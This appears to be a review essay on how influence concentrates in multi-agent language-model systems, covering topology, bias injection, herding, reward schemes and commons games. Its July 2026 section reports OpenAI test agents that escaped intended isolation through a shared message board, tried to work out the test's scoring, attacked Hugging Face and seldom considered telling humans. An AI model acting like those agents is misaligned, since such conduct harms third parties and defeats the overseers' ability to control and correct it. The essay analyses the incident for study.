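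More letters stayed in use in clustered networks than in well-mixed ones at every memory length, and longer memories increased the number in both. With a memory of ten, clustered networks reached their final number of letters after about 190 encounters, compared with 615 in well-mixed networks. With a memory of two, clustered networks were slower, taking 926 encounters compared with 419. An agent in a cluster keeps receiving the same letter from the same few partners, and a longer memory lets this evidence accumulate.

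Pairs can coordinate well while the population stays divided. In clustered networks where agents had a memory of ten, they matched in 89 per cent of their final encounters. A designer who monitored only pairwise success could easily miss the division. Designers could also choose such a network to let groups keep their own ways of working.

Agents that connected different parts of a network did worse than their peers in all eight networks, and the gap was larger when agents had longer memories. Methods for measuring power often single out these brokers, but in this game their position exposed them to conflicting letters and lowered their scores. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured success rather than influence, however, and a broker that often fails to match could still carry a letter from one cluster to another.

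The surviving letters might disappear in longer runs. These runs had 100 encounters per agent, while Passaro's simulations allowed up to 100,000. It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond Gemini. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini chose the same letter as Gemini for about 95 per cent of 240 sampled memories, but nobody reran the games with them, and small differences between models can grow over many encounters.

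### Biased answers from the centre

*Corrupting Ties* studies a case where what a hub spreads matters more than it does with interchangeable letters. Groups of five agents predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, will reoffend or will return to hospital, using 1,000 cases for each task. The researchers replaced selected answers with "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, along with an openly sexist reason, and compared the later decisions with those from runs in which no answers were replaced.

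In the star, the centre answers first, the four outer agents respond, and the centre makes the final decision. When the researchers replaced the centre's first answer with a biased one in groups of Qwen3-8B agents, the outer agents changed about 27 per cent of their answers and the centre changed about 22 per cent of its final decisions. Replacing the answers of one to three outer agents changed almost nothing. Replacing all four changed about 13.5 per cent of the centre's decisions, which was still less than the effect of replacing the centre's first answer alone. The order of speaking probably contributed to this difference, because the centre spoke both first and last.

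Chains were vulnerable too. Replacing a single answer changed 25 or 32 per cent of the next Qwen3-8B agent's answers, depending on its position in the chain. In fully connected groups, agents changed only about 12 per cent of their answers, even after researchers replaced four of the five first answers. Voting can't fully explain this stability, because the figure counts individual answers before the majority vote. Seeing several answers at once also seems to make agents less likely to change their own.

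The direction of the changes depended on the model. Qwen3-8B adopted the bias. In chains, Gemma 4 26B changed many answers, mostly away from the bias, and Gemma 4 12B changed many in no consistent direction. An injection near the end of the chain flipped up to 20 per cent of Gemma 4 12B's final decisions, but the measured gap between men and women barely changed. An auditor who knows which positions are vulnerable can therefore predict where a disturbance will have a large effect, but not what that effect will be.

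### Whether topology decides safety

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that the topology of a multi-agent system, not the weights of its models, determines whether it is safe. They argue that scale and alignment change how strong the effects are, but not the kind of failure.

Their evidence comes from 5,760 invented loan applications, covering every combination of six attributes such as credit score, income and age. Four agents with fixed roles (a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate) assessed each application. In the sequential design, each agent saw the earlier assessments and the last one decided, and the researchers tried all 24 possible orders. In the parallel design, the four worked separately and a fifth agent, the judge, decided. All agents in a run used the same model, and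 the models ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

The order of the agents strongly affected approval rates, which were lowest with the risk manager first and highest with the data scientist first. For the smallest model, they ranged from 67 to more than 95 per cent. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Elsewhere it gives a spread of 59 percentage points for small models, and for large models it gives both 14 and more than 21. Even a spread of 14 points would matter to an applicant, because the roles, instructions and application were all the same. The parallel design necessarily had no such variation, because its agents could not see each other and so had no order.

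Bajaj and colleagues also found that large models corrected each other less than small ones did in the sequential design. Small models agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected about 20 per cent of errors, while models with 70 billion parameters or more agreed over 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected almost none. This fits the earlier finding that more capable models follow majorities more strongly. In a chain of large models, the first agent has nearly all the control, even though the last one formally decides.

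The paper considers the objection that better-aligned agents would avoid these failures. It replies that the agents were identical in every arrangement, so they cannot explain the differences between arrangements. This is a good argument that topology matters, but it doesn't show that the models are unimportant. Testing that would require changing the model while keeping the topology fixed.

The researchers also tested different models in the same arrangement, and the results contradict the strong claim. In the parallel design, the judge with 3 billion parameters approved about 98 per cent of all applications, including 95 per cent of those with low credit scores. Outcomes were nearly equal across demographic groups, but only because the system had stopped distinguishing good risks from bad ones. With Llama 3.1 70B as the only change, the system still distinguished between them, approving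 75 per cent of applications with low scores and 90 per cent of those with high scores. Bajaj and colleagues attribute the smaller model's failure to insufficient model capacity.

The other experiments also count against it. The same sparse network makes a convention easier to overturn with Phi-4 and harder with Llama, and a biased answer in the same chain pushes Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 26B in opposite directions. All of this evidence is consistent with a weaker claim, that the same agents can produce different results as a group when the topology changes. The weaker claim is enough to support the paper's practical proposals, such as testing a system in several orders and arrangements before deployment and disclosing the arrangement to regulators.

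### The case for a centre

If hubs are such effective places to spread a bad choice, designers need a good reason to build them. The usual one is that a coordinator can catch other agents' mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple formal version. Suppose n agents work on separate parts of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. Without a check, the probability of failure is

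1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a coordinator checks all the work and catches each error with probability d, the chance that an agent introduces an uncaught error falls from p to p(1 − d). With four agents and p = 0.05, the group fails 18.5 per cent of the time without a check, and 4.9 per cent of the time if the coordinator catches three quarters of the errors. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely to be caught. A coordinator that runs on the same model as the workers may overlook the errors they tend to make.

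*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive measurements. It compares a single agent with four kinds of group in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, using nine models and six sets of tasks, from financial analysis to software engineering. Agents in independent groups worked without contact, centralised groups had a coordinator, decentralised groups debated among themselves, and hybrid groups combined a coordinator with direct contact between workers. All had the same computing budget.

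| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Error amplification in the work record |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 |

The last column is an estimate by Kim and colleagues, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed at more than half the tasks. Their separate measure of failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's level. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 and 4.4 alongside its theorem, but the ratio in the theorem cannot exceed the number of agents, and the main experiments had at most four, so the two must measure different things. In the statistical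 analysis by Kim and colleagues, error amplification had no significant effect on success once they accounted for the other features of coordination.

There is still decent evidence that a coordinator catches some mistakes. Centralised groups left out information they had already established in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.2 per cent for decentralised groups and 24.1 per cent for independent ones. They also contradicted themselves less often. But the independent groups were a weak baseline, because the program joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. The result is little evidence of how a coordinator compares with independent agents whose answers go to a vote.

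Which structure performs best also depends on the task. In the financial tasks, where several agents can research different questions at once, centralised groups solved 63.1 per cent, debating groups 60.9 per cent and a single agent 34.9 per cent. In a planning game where each step depends on the last, the single agent solved 56.8 per cent, debating groups 33.2 per cent and centralised groups 28.2 per cent.

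The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from checking the work, and peers can do much of that. A coordinator may still be useful where omissions have serious consequences or somebody has to be accountable for the result. The coordinator need not be the strongest agent in the group. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in a web-browsing task, centralised groups did better with strong workers than with a strong coordinator in all three model families.

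## How visible popularity and rewards concentrate influence

A hub has influence because of its position in a network, but influence can also concentrate among agents in identical positions if they can see what earlier agents chose. Suppose agents choose one after another between two equally good code libraries, and each sees how many earlier agents chose each one. By chance, the first ten split 6 to 4. If later agents take the counts as a sign of quality, the eleventh will probably choose the leader, the twelfth will then see a larger lead, and the gap can keep growing.

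Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage. How far it goes depends on how strongly agents respond to the counts. Venkatesh and Cui use a formula for this in their study of large agent teams. If option i has xᵢ earlier choices, the next agent picks it with probability

xᵢʳ / Σⱼ xⱼʳ,

where r is the strength of the reinforcement. At a count of 6 to 4, the next agent chooses the leader with probability 0.5 if r is 0, 0.6 if r is 1 and 0.69 if r is 2. In the long run, an r below 1 lets the shares drift back towards an even split, while an r above 1 eventually gives one option almost every new choice. If r is exactly 1, the shares settle down, but early luck decides where. When both options start with a single choice, every final split is equally likely.

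The agents in the experiments with letters also followed majorities, but they could switch, and the list showed only their current choices. A count of recommendations or downloads only goes up, so early choices made by chance stay in it permanently.

### From Music Lab to language models

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the Music Lab experiment, which tested cumulative advantage on 14,341 people who could download songs they had never heard. Only some participants saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided those who saw the counts into parallel "worlds", each with its own counts. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict.

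Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 168,480 language-model agents. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know from its training which ones were popular, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, gender, home country and taste in music. The agents acted one at a time, once each, and exchanged no messages. Each agent picked four titles from the list, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song.

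Each of 13 models supplied the agents for 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw the song titles in random order, without recommendation counts. In eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, the order was also random, but agents saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents in the same world. In eight strong-influence worlds, also of 720 agents each, agents saw these counts and the list put the most recommended songs first. All counts started at zero.

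The table gives the mean Gini coefficient for the songs' shares of recommendations, which measures inequality among songs rather than among agents. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer.

| Models | Independent | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| Eight non-reasoning models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

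Recommendations were already quite concentrated in the independent worlds, where no agent could influence another, while the figure for humans without influence was only 0.187. Copies of one model probably favor many of the same titles, even with different invented personalities. Showing counts made recommendations much more unequal. Sorting the list by popularity added less inequality, and the difference between weak and strong influence was not statistically significant.

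Among people, the Gini coefficient rose by 0.153 under weak influence and by 0.311 under strong influence. It rose more among the non-reasoning models (0.342 and 0.443) and less among the reasoning models (0.129 and 0.194). However, the Gini coefficient for 48 songs cannot exceed about 0.98, and the reasoning models started much closer to that limit than people did. Their rises covered 29 and 43 per cent of the remaining distance, compared with 19 and 39 per cent for people. So it isn't clear that reasoning models are less prone than people to this kind of concentration.

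The comparison with people is rough. Music Lab participants listened to recordings, chose how many to try and downloaded what they liked. They also strongly preferred songs near the top of a list, even when the order was random, but most of the models did not. Part of the rise among people under strong influence may therefore come from the songs' position on the screen.

### Luck and quality

A high Gini coefficient means that a few songs received a large share of the recommendations, but it doesn't measure whether they did so on merit. Comparing parallel worlds can help test this, because a song that is popular on merit should be popular in all of them. For the non-reasoning models, the most popular songs often differed between strong-influence worlds. A song's share of recommendations differed by an average of 2.9 percentage points between two such worlds, although the average share was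 only 2.1 per cent. Over all 48 songs, the recommendations in two such worlds therefore overlapped by only about 30 per cent, compared with about 93 per cent for two random halves of the independent world.

Hashemi and colleagues also checked how well the choices of the first 30 agents in each world predicted those of the other 690. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the correlation between songs' early and later shares was 0.998, but the correlation between their shares in the influence worlds and in the independent world was only 0.118. With GPT-5, the two correlations were 0.889 and 0.815. Early choices reflect taste as well as luck, so a high correlation between early and later shares alone is weak evidence of luck. Gemma's low correlation with the independent world is much better evidence, because it shows that the early ranking had little to do with which songs the model chooses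 without influence.

Taste still mattered somewhat, as the correlation with the independent world was positive for all 13 models. In the original Music Lab, Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs seldom failed and the worst seldom succeeded, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest. Human participants also corrected early accidents. In 15 of 16 influence worlds, their later downloads matched independent taste better than their earlier ones. The models showed no consistent correction, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero, though longer runs might have produced a correction.

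"Quality" here means a song's popularity among agents that see no popularity counts. With language models, this reflects one model's taste in titles and lyrics, so a group that recommends different songs has not made a mistake. The same process would be more worrying among agents that review scientific papers or choose code libraries, where some options really are better.

More capable models departed less from their independent choices. Under strong influence, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and how far it departed was −0.85. This seems to conflict with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that more capable models follow majorities more strongly. The tasks may explain the difference. De Marzo's agents had little information except other agents' choices, and their newer models used minimal or no reasoning. Hashemi's agents could compare lyrics with an assigned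 taste, and the reasoning models had time to do so. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like theirs, but they warn that harder tasks, incentives and social pressure could make them herd more.

### Who controls a popular choice

A few early choices affected the outcome so much that anyone who could supply or fake them would gain real control over it. A song's popularity alone did not give any agent such control, because the agents all had the same rights and the early ones did not know that their choices would count for more.

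In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) showed 12,207 people inverted popularity counts, so that unpopular songs looked popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the most appealing songs eventually recovered. Hashemi and colleagues' results suggest that many of the non-reasoning models would be easy to mislead in this way, although their study did not use false counts.

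Whoever designs the list has more dependable control. Sorting the list by popularity moved the recommendations further from the independent ones for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. Letting each agent read twelve songs instead of four moved them closer for all 13 models and reduced the average gap by about 37 per cent. Making the models' output less random did not help. A designer who wants to keep choices varied could therefore randomise the order, lengthen the shortlist or hide the counts until an agent has chosen. Hiding the counts removes the feedback completely, but it also removes any useful information they contain.

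### Workload in large teams

Cumulative advantage can also affect who does the work. In the teams that Venkatesh and Cui studied, agents proposed claims that other agents could revise, dispute, merge or delegate from. Venkatesh and Cui call the busiest agents an "intellectual elite". This elite did a larger share of the work in bigger teams, which they attribute to busy claims attracting further activity. The last column of the table gives the effective number of agents, calculated by multiplying their ratio of effective to actual agents by team size.

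| Agents | Gini | Effective number as a share of all agents | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.88 | about 7 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.81 | about 26 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.73 | about 93 |
| 512 | 0.39 | 0.64 | about 328 |

On these figures, larger teams spread the work less evenly but over many more agents. A team with the equivalent of 328 equal contributors hardly has an elite in the usual sense of a small group in control.

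However, the same appendix table gives the top agent in teams of eight a share of 4 per cent, which is impossible. Eight shares average 12.5 per cent, so the largest cannot be smaller than that. Averaging over many runs can't explain the figure, because the minimum applies to every run. The column might refer to the top 1 per cent of agents, but 1 per cent of a team of eight is less than a tenth of one agent. Venkatesh and Cui don't explain the figure.

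Other numbers are hard to reconcile. In teams of 512, the top agent supposedly did 11 per cent of the work. If the effective number comes from squared shares, one share of that size limits it to about 83, far below the reported 328. A formula based on entropy would allow a higher value, and so might averaging over very different runs, but Venkatesh and Cui don't say which formula they used. One table of recorded events lists five categories that sum to about 1.32 million but gives the total as more than 1.5 million. The rise in the Gini from 0.20 to 0.39 may be real, but it is doubtful until someone checks it against the original records.

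The reported reinforcement is also weak. Venkatesh and Cui estimate that r is between 0.07 and 0.16, depending on the model. Even at 0.16, a claim with ten times as much activity as another is only about 1.4 times as likely to attract the next step. Among a fixed set of claims, reinforcement this weak would eventually even out differences in activity. Teams could still become unequal in short runs where new claims keep appearing, but this is far from a process in which early leaders end up with all the activity.

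How agents are connected may matter more than how many there are. With GPT-4o-mini, the busiest tenth of agents did 17 per cent of the work in chains, 21 per cent in hierarchies and 32 per cent in both stars and fully connected teams. If these figures are sound, connecting every agent to every other did not spread the work more evenly than routing everything through a central agent.

Venkatesh and Cui measure an agent's contribution by how many claims it produced, which doesn't show whether it controlled the team's answer. An agent with many claims might be steering the team, or it might be stuck in an argument that a later merge ignores. Of the runs with the most intense coordination, 68 per cent failed, and the failed ones had more disputes and fewer merges than the successful ones. So the busiest agents may often have been busy because their teams weren't settling disputes. To test for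 control, researchers would have to remove an agent's claims and check whether the final answer changes.

### A live contest with taxes and refunds

Rewards can also widen a lead, because an agent can earn more when others already build on its work. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei Zhenbing and Lei Chang, November 2026) describes nine days of a contest on AITRAP, a public platform. There, 22 agents, each running on a different commercial model, post reasoning steps and can extend, branch from or combine earlier posts. They had made about 96,000 posts by the end of October.

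An agent earns credits for each post and pays tax on its total for the day. The rate is 25 per cent on the first 200 credits, 50 per cent on the next 200 and 75 per cent on anything above 400. An agent that earns 600 credits in a day therefore keeps 300. When a post gets its first continuation, its creator gets back 90 per cent of the tax on that post. The creator also gets most of a 10 per cent fee on the reward for each post that extends its own.

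The refund cancels much of the tax on posts that other agents extend. For a post taxed at 75 per cent, the effective rate falls to 7.5 per cent. The tax therefore falls mainly on posts that nobody extends, so it is poorly suited to restraining popular agents. One rule does counteract popularity, by paying a bonus of 180 credits to the first agent to extend another agent's post, provided that the post is deep enough in a chain. If the creator extends its own post first, nobody can earn the bonus.

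Lei and Lei predicted a Gini above 0.7 for the agents' scores. The measured value stayed at about 0.58 on three dates between 22 and 25 October, but the wide uncertainty interval reaches just above 0.7, so they rightly call the result inconclusive. The prediction was reasonable when they made it on 18 or 19 October. On 19 October, the top four agents held 97.2 per cent of the total score, which implies a Gini of at least 0.79 across 22 seats and an effective number of agents no higher than about 4.

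By 25 October, the top four held 49.4 per cent of the score, and the effective number could have been as high as 11. The top ten of the 22 seats still held over 92 per cent, but this is less extreme than it sounds because they made up nearly half of the field. Most of the change seems to have been score moving from the top four to the next six.

Lei and Lei credit taxes and refunds with making scores more equal than post counts, but they had no comparison without these rules. They report first seeing a refund on 24 October, when the Gini had already been near 0.58 for two days. The platform had also cut its top tax rate from 98 to 75 per cent on 19 October, which on its own should have helped the leaders. On 21 October it raised the rewards for branching and combining posts and changed how some agents choose what to do. Any of these changes could have reduced the top four's lead, and Lei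 and Lei don't claim to know which one did.

The 22 seats were all the participants, so the Gini describes the contest at that moment without sampling error. The wide interval concerns what a similar contest with other agents would show. Lei and Lei calculated it by repeatedly drawing seats at random, as if they were independent, although the agents earn credits from each other's posts. The contest also ran only once, without parallel worlds like those in the music experiment, so it is impossible to tell whether an agent led because of its model, its luck or the rules. Some seats may belong to the same owner, and merging those seats raises the Gini to 0.625 and the share of the top four to 56.7 per cent.

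A high score is also a poor measure of control. One agent scored 7,782 with eight posts, while another scored 178 with 3,533 posts. The score seems to depend heavily on how often others extend an agent's posts, which reflects influence better than the number of posts does. But an agent that extends a post may be correcting it or collecting a reward, and Lei and Lei did not measure whether popular posts changed anyone's conclusions.

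The operator had a clearer form of control. Lei Zhenbing created the platform and made the rule changes that he and Lei Chang then studied. Within three days, he rewrote the tax and changed how agents choose their actions, and no agent in the contest could do either. He states that he operates none of the seats, but he made test posts through one of them, apparently one of the two with the highest scores. The other evidence he cites in support comes from another agent on the platform and from discussions on its message board. His conflict of interest is a good reason to treat the figures cautiously.

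## The agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In the cases so far, a researcher or a platform operator decided how the agents could interact. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents organised themselves during a test in which OpenAI meant each to work alone. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it from 7 July. Some found a channel that OpenAI had not meant them to have and used it as a shared message board.

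*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly because they hoped to learn how the test was scored.

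The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues warn that this analysis may have made the investigated agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. Any claim about the group's structure therefore calls for caution.

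### What the messages were for

Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by patterns in their wording. The table leaves out the 5,161 files they identified from the same period.

| Type of message | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

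The agents mostly used the board to pool what they knew. The coordination row probably understates how much they directed each other, because an agent can word an assignment as a request.

Every agent on the board could read every message, so the group was in principle fully connected, but the agents divided the traffic into smaller conversations. About 25,000 messages named a particular recipient. As the main list became too long to read, agents began to set up personal mailboxes. The first clear mailbox, created on 9 July, never received a message. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first. A further mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within about seven minutes a different agent had looked at it and copied the pattern. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent about 19,500 messages through mailboxes. The convention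 spread without a designer, like the letters in the naming game, but this is weak evidence of conformity because a mailbox also saved its user some reading.

### Teams and roles

OpenAI had given some agents identical tasks, and several of them formed teams with their "exact duplicates". One team had a rule that only a member called B could change a shared file. When the file disappeared and B stopped responding, another member, D, weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing. D checked what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D.

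By 10 July, most messages were about larger projects, in which dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks worked together. Many of their tasks had no permitted solution, so these agents shared the aim of getting a passing score anyway. The projects had owners, who were responsible for a line of work, and recruiters, who looked for volunteers to run risky experiments.

One agent, which arrived about ten hours after the board began, became especially prominent. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent its notes to the newcomer, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 20 per cent of all assignments on 9 July, about 5 per cent by 11 July and about 10 per cent over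 its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Because the sample is small, this is compatible with a true share between about 17 and 48 per cent.

Budgets seem to have influenced which roles agents took. The founder handed over its work because the newcomer could run for longer, and an agent that later helped lead the attack also mentioned its large budget as a reason to help others. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, because these had less to lose from an experiment that could ruin their own task. By giving agents unequal budgets, OpenAI may have helped determine which ones led and which took the risks, even though it appointed no leaders. The evidence for this is limited to a handful of cases, and Wijk and colleagues don't compare the budgets of coordinators with those of other agents.

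Some agents gave up their own prospects under pressure. One that had promised to run a risky experiment reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost and the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent apparently gave in, though the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment. Nobody could force it to comply, so the other agents influenced it without formal authority.

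### Whether a hierarchy arose

David Rein, a METR staff member who did not take part in the investigation, wrote on X that the agents had developed a hierarchy, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The chains of delegation and the attack on Hugging Face both support his claim. In the attack, several agents assigned others to particular parts of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators.

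But the ranks were not fixed or enforceable. The most prominent coordinator of the earlier projects played only a minor part in leading the attack. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from acting. Many obeyed, but one agent noted that many others were violating a hold. Another gave the group about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when no one replied.

Most agents also joined the attack without an order. On 11 July, one agent made a discovery that made the attack possible, a second confirmed it on the board, and hundreds changed what they were working on. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent soon took part. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scoring system in 97 of them and a direct assignment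 or division of labour in only 25. An agent could receive more than one label, and nobody checked the labels in detail.

So a few discoverers could redirect the group without giving orders. One agent explained its choice: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the majority-following seen in the experiments with letters and opinions. However, nearly all of these agents had the same reason to join, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced each other.

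The main text of the report doesn't measure how unequal the group was. It gives no count of messages per agent, no Gini coefficient and no estimate of how often agents carried out their assignments. But the coordinator's share of assignments limits how evenly the issuing of assignments could have been spread. If one agent issues a share s of the assignments, the effective number of agents issuing them (one divided by the sum of the squared shares) cannot exceed 1/s². The coordinator's share was about 20 per cent on 9 July, so the effective number was at most about 25. Its share of 5 per cent by 11 July would allow up to 400, but assignments may not have become more evenly spread, because other coordinators had become active and may have had larger shares.

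"Hierarchy" fairly describes how the agents delegated work, but the word is too strong if it means a stable chain of command. The group was also not entirely flat at the start, since the agents had different budgets and arrived at different times. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have learned to give and accept assignments in training rather than on the board.

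Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents, including all eleven coordinators, stopped at the same time, and activity in the attack fell sharply. The drop doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary agents had stopped too and the attack had not produced the information they were after. By 13 July, another agent had become an important coordinator, so the role could evidently be filled again, at least in a smaller group. After a case of mistaken identity, this agent introduced signed messages so that others could check who had sent an instruction. At least 19 agents published keys for these signatures.

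Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, each member reacts to its neighbours, while a tribe has shared norms, ideals and institutions that last. The holds, vetoes and signatures fit his description of a tribe, but the rush into the attack looks at least as much like a swarm. A few days of activity is also limited evidence for his comparison with the development of human culture, especially since the signatures appeared only on the last day the investigators studied.

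### Agents that stayed out or objected

ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that a few agents refused to join. The main text by Wijk and colleagues describes only one that stayed out entirely, after recognising the activity as malicious. Roughly 500 agents used the board but did not join the attack, though many of them were active at other times, so not all were objectors. The transcripts cover only agents that had contact with the board, so they can't show whether any of the other tens of thousands noticed a way to communicate and did not use it.

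Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but fewer acted on their doubts. One avoided actions that could have damaged Hugging Face's systems but continued with the rest of the attack. The clearest successful objection was to a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. The agent with the plan asked the board for consent and dropped the plan after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. Judging by its name, the agent that objected was the one whose discovery had set off the attack. A norm the agents had made themselves could therefore restrain one of them, but it did not protect Hugging Face from the attack.

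No agent in the transcripts alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only between three and six cases where an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their task, some saw no easy way to do it, and some took their concerns to the board instead, treating it as a reasonable authority. An obvious reporting channel might have helped the agents that saw no easy way to report, but probably not the others.

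### Isolation as a safeguard

Isolation is the most restrictive topology because it has no links between agents. If it works, it prevents hubs, herding and majority-following, since no agent can see what another does. In July, isolation failed as a structural safeguard because the agents depended on a shared service for their work and their actual network was not the one OpenAI had planned.

There had also been an earlier failure. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports OpenAI's finding that agents had been leaving notes for each other during training since May. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which erased the earlier messages, but a new board was running by 8 July. Erasing the messages evidently wasn't enough, because new agents could start again without them.

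Once isolation had failed, the agents had no rules for dealing with each other except those they made up. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a very long run. In some experiments, for instance, one agent risked its own run and the others received the result. By 13 July the group still had not found a general way to fool the scoring system, and the investigators can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. A developer that tests agents only in isolation may nonetheless underestimate what they can do if the isolation breaks.

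For several days, the board influenced what these agents worked on more than OpenAI did. OpenAI could still end their runs, and ITWeb reports that it began doing so on 19 July, after its monitoring flagged the activity. The 1,200 agents therefore had one principal throughout, which could stop all of them once it noticed what they were doing.

The agents were also very similar. About 95 per cent ran on a single internal OpenAI model, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be why the agents often understood cryptic messages immediately. The investigators noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. That is less surprising when helping the group doesn't conflict with any owner's interests. Agents of rival companies would have reasons to withhold discoveries or mislead each other, so this case provides little evidence about whether they would organise in the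 same way.

Some evidence suggests that the behaviour extended beyond ExploitGym. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts by agents that pooled answers during a timed web-search task. It describes these agents as separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, though they also identified themselves as OpenAI's.

Neither case had a comparison group, so researchers would have to repeat the test and change one factor at a time to find out whether the model, the impossible tasks, the unequal budgets or the board mattered most. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model even during their investigation, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

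## One agent with power over a shared resource

The coordinators on the July message board had influence, but they could not take anything from an agent that refused to help. Rules can give an agent that power. If several agents share a monthly computing budget and one draws last, without a limit, the others depend on what it leaves them, even if it never gives them an order.

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested such situations with SovSim, a simulation in which four language-model agents draw from a renewable pool for up to 12 rounds. Its rules come from an experiment with people, and its repeated rounds from an earlier simulation of agents with equal rights.

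### Bosses and kings among people

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put 280 students into groups of four. In half of their games, each group shared a pool of $120, and each member could take up to $30 in steps of $3. Taking $3 earned the taker $1, while leaving it earned each of the four members $0.75. Each $3 taken therefore made the taker 25 cents better off but cost the group as a whole $2. The students played only once and did not know who else was in their group.

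In the first version, all four chose at the same time. In the second, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that remained. Groups with a boss earned less on average than groups of equals, but with only eight or nine groups of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 19 groups with a king earned significantly less than either. Ordinary members of these groups took about $17 each, which left about $70, and the average king took about $48 of that.

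Other kings were much less greedy with the same power. In a paired game with the same possible payoffs, the students started with private money and could contribute it to a common fund. Ordinary members were about equally generous in both games. Kings took $18 more than the ordinary limit from the common pool, but the equivalent figure for the common fund was only 63 cents. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity, since a contribution looks like a gift and money left in a pool does not. SovSim uses only the common pool, where human kings did the most damage, so its results may be too pessimistic for agents that build up a shared resource themselves.

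Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024), in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, found that unequal power was detrimental even when people played repeatedly, which might be expected to make them restrain themselves more. They describe this power as a combination of privileged information and a wider choice of actions. SovSim partly separates the two.

### Four games with one pool

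*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the earlier simulation, GovSim. Five agents with equal rights, all running on the same model, share a resource such as a fishery, and each must balance its own harvest against the survival of the stock. Only the most capable models ever sustained the resource, and the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Communication between the agents was key to success.

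SovSim has four agents instead of five and does not let them talk. Each round represents a month, and Borah compares four games:

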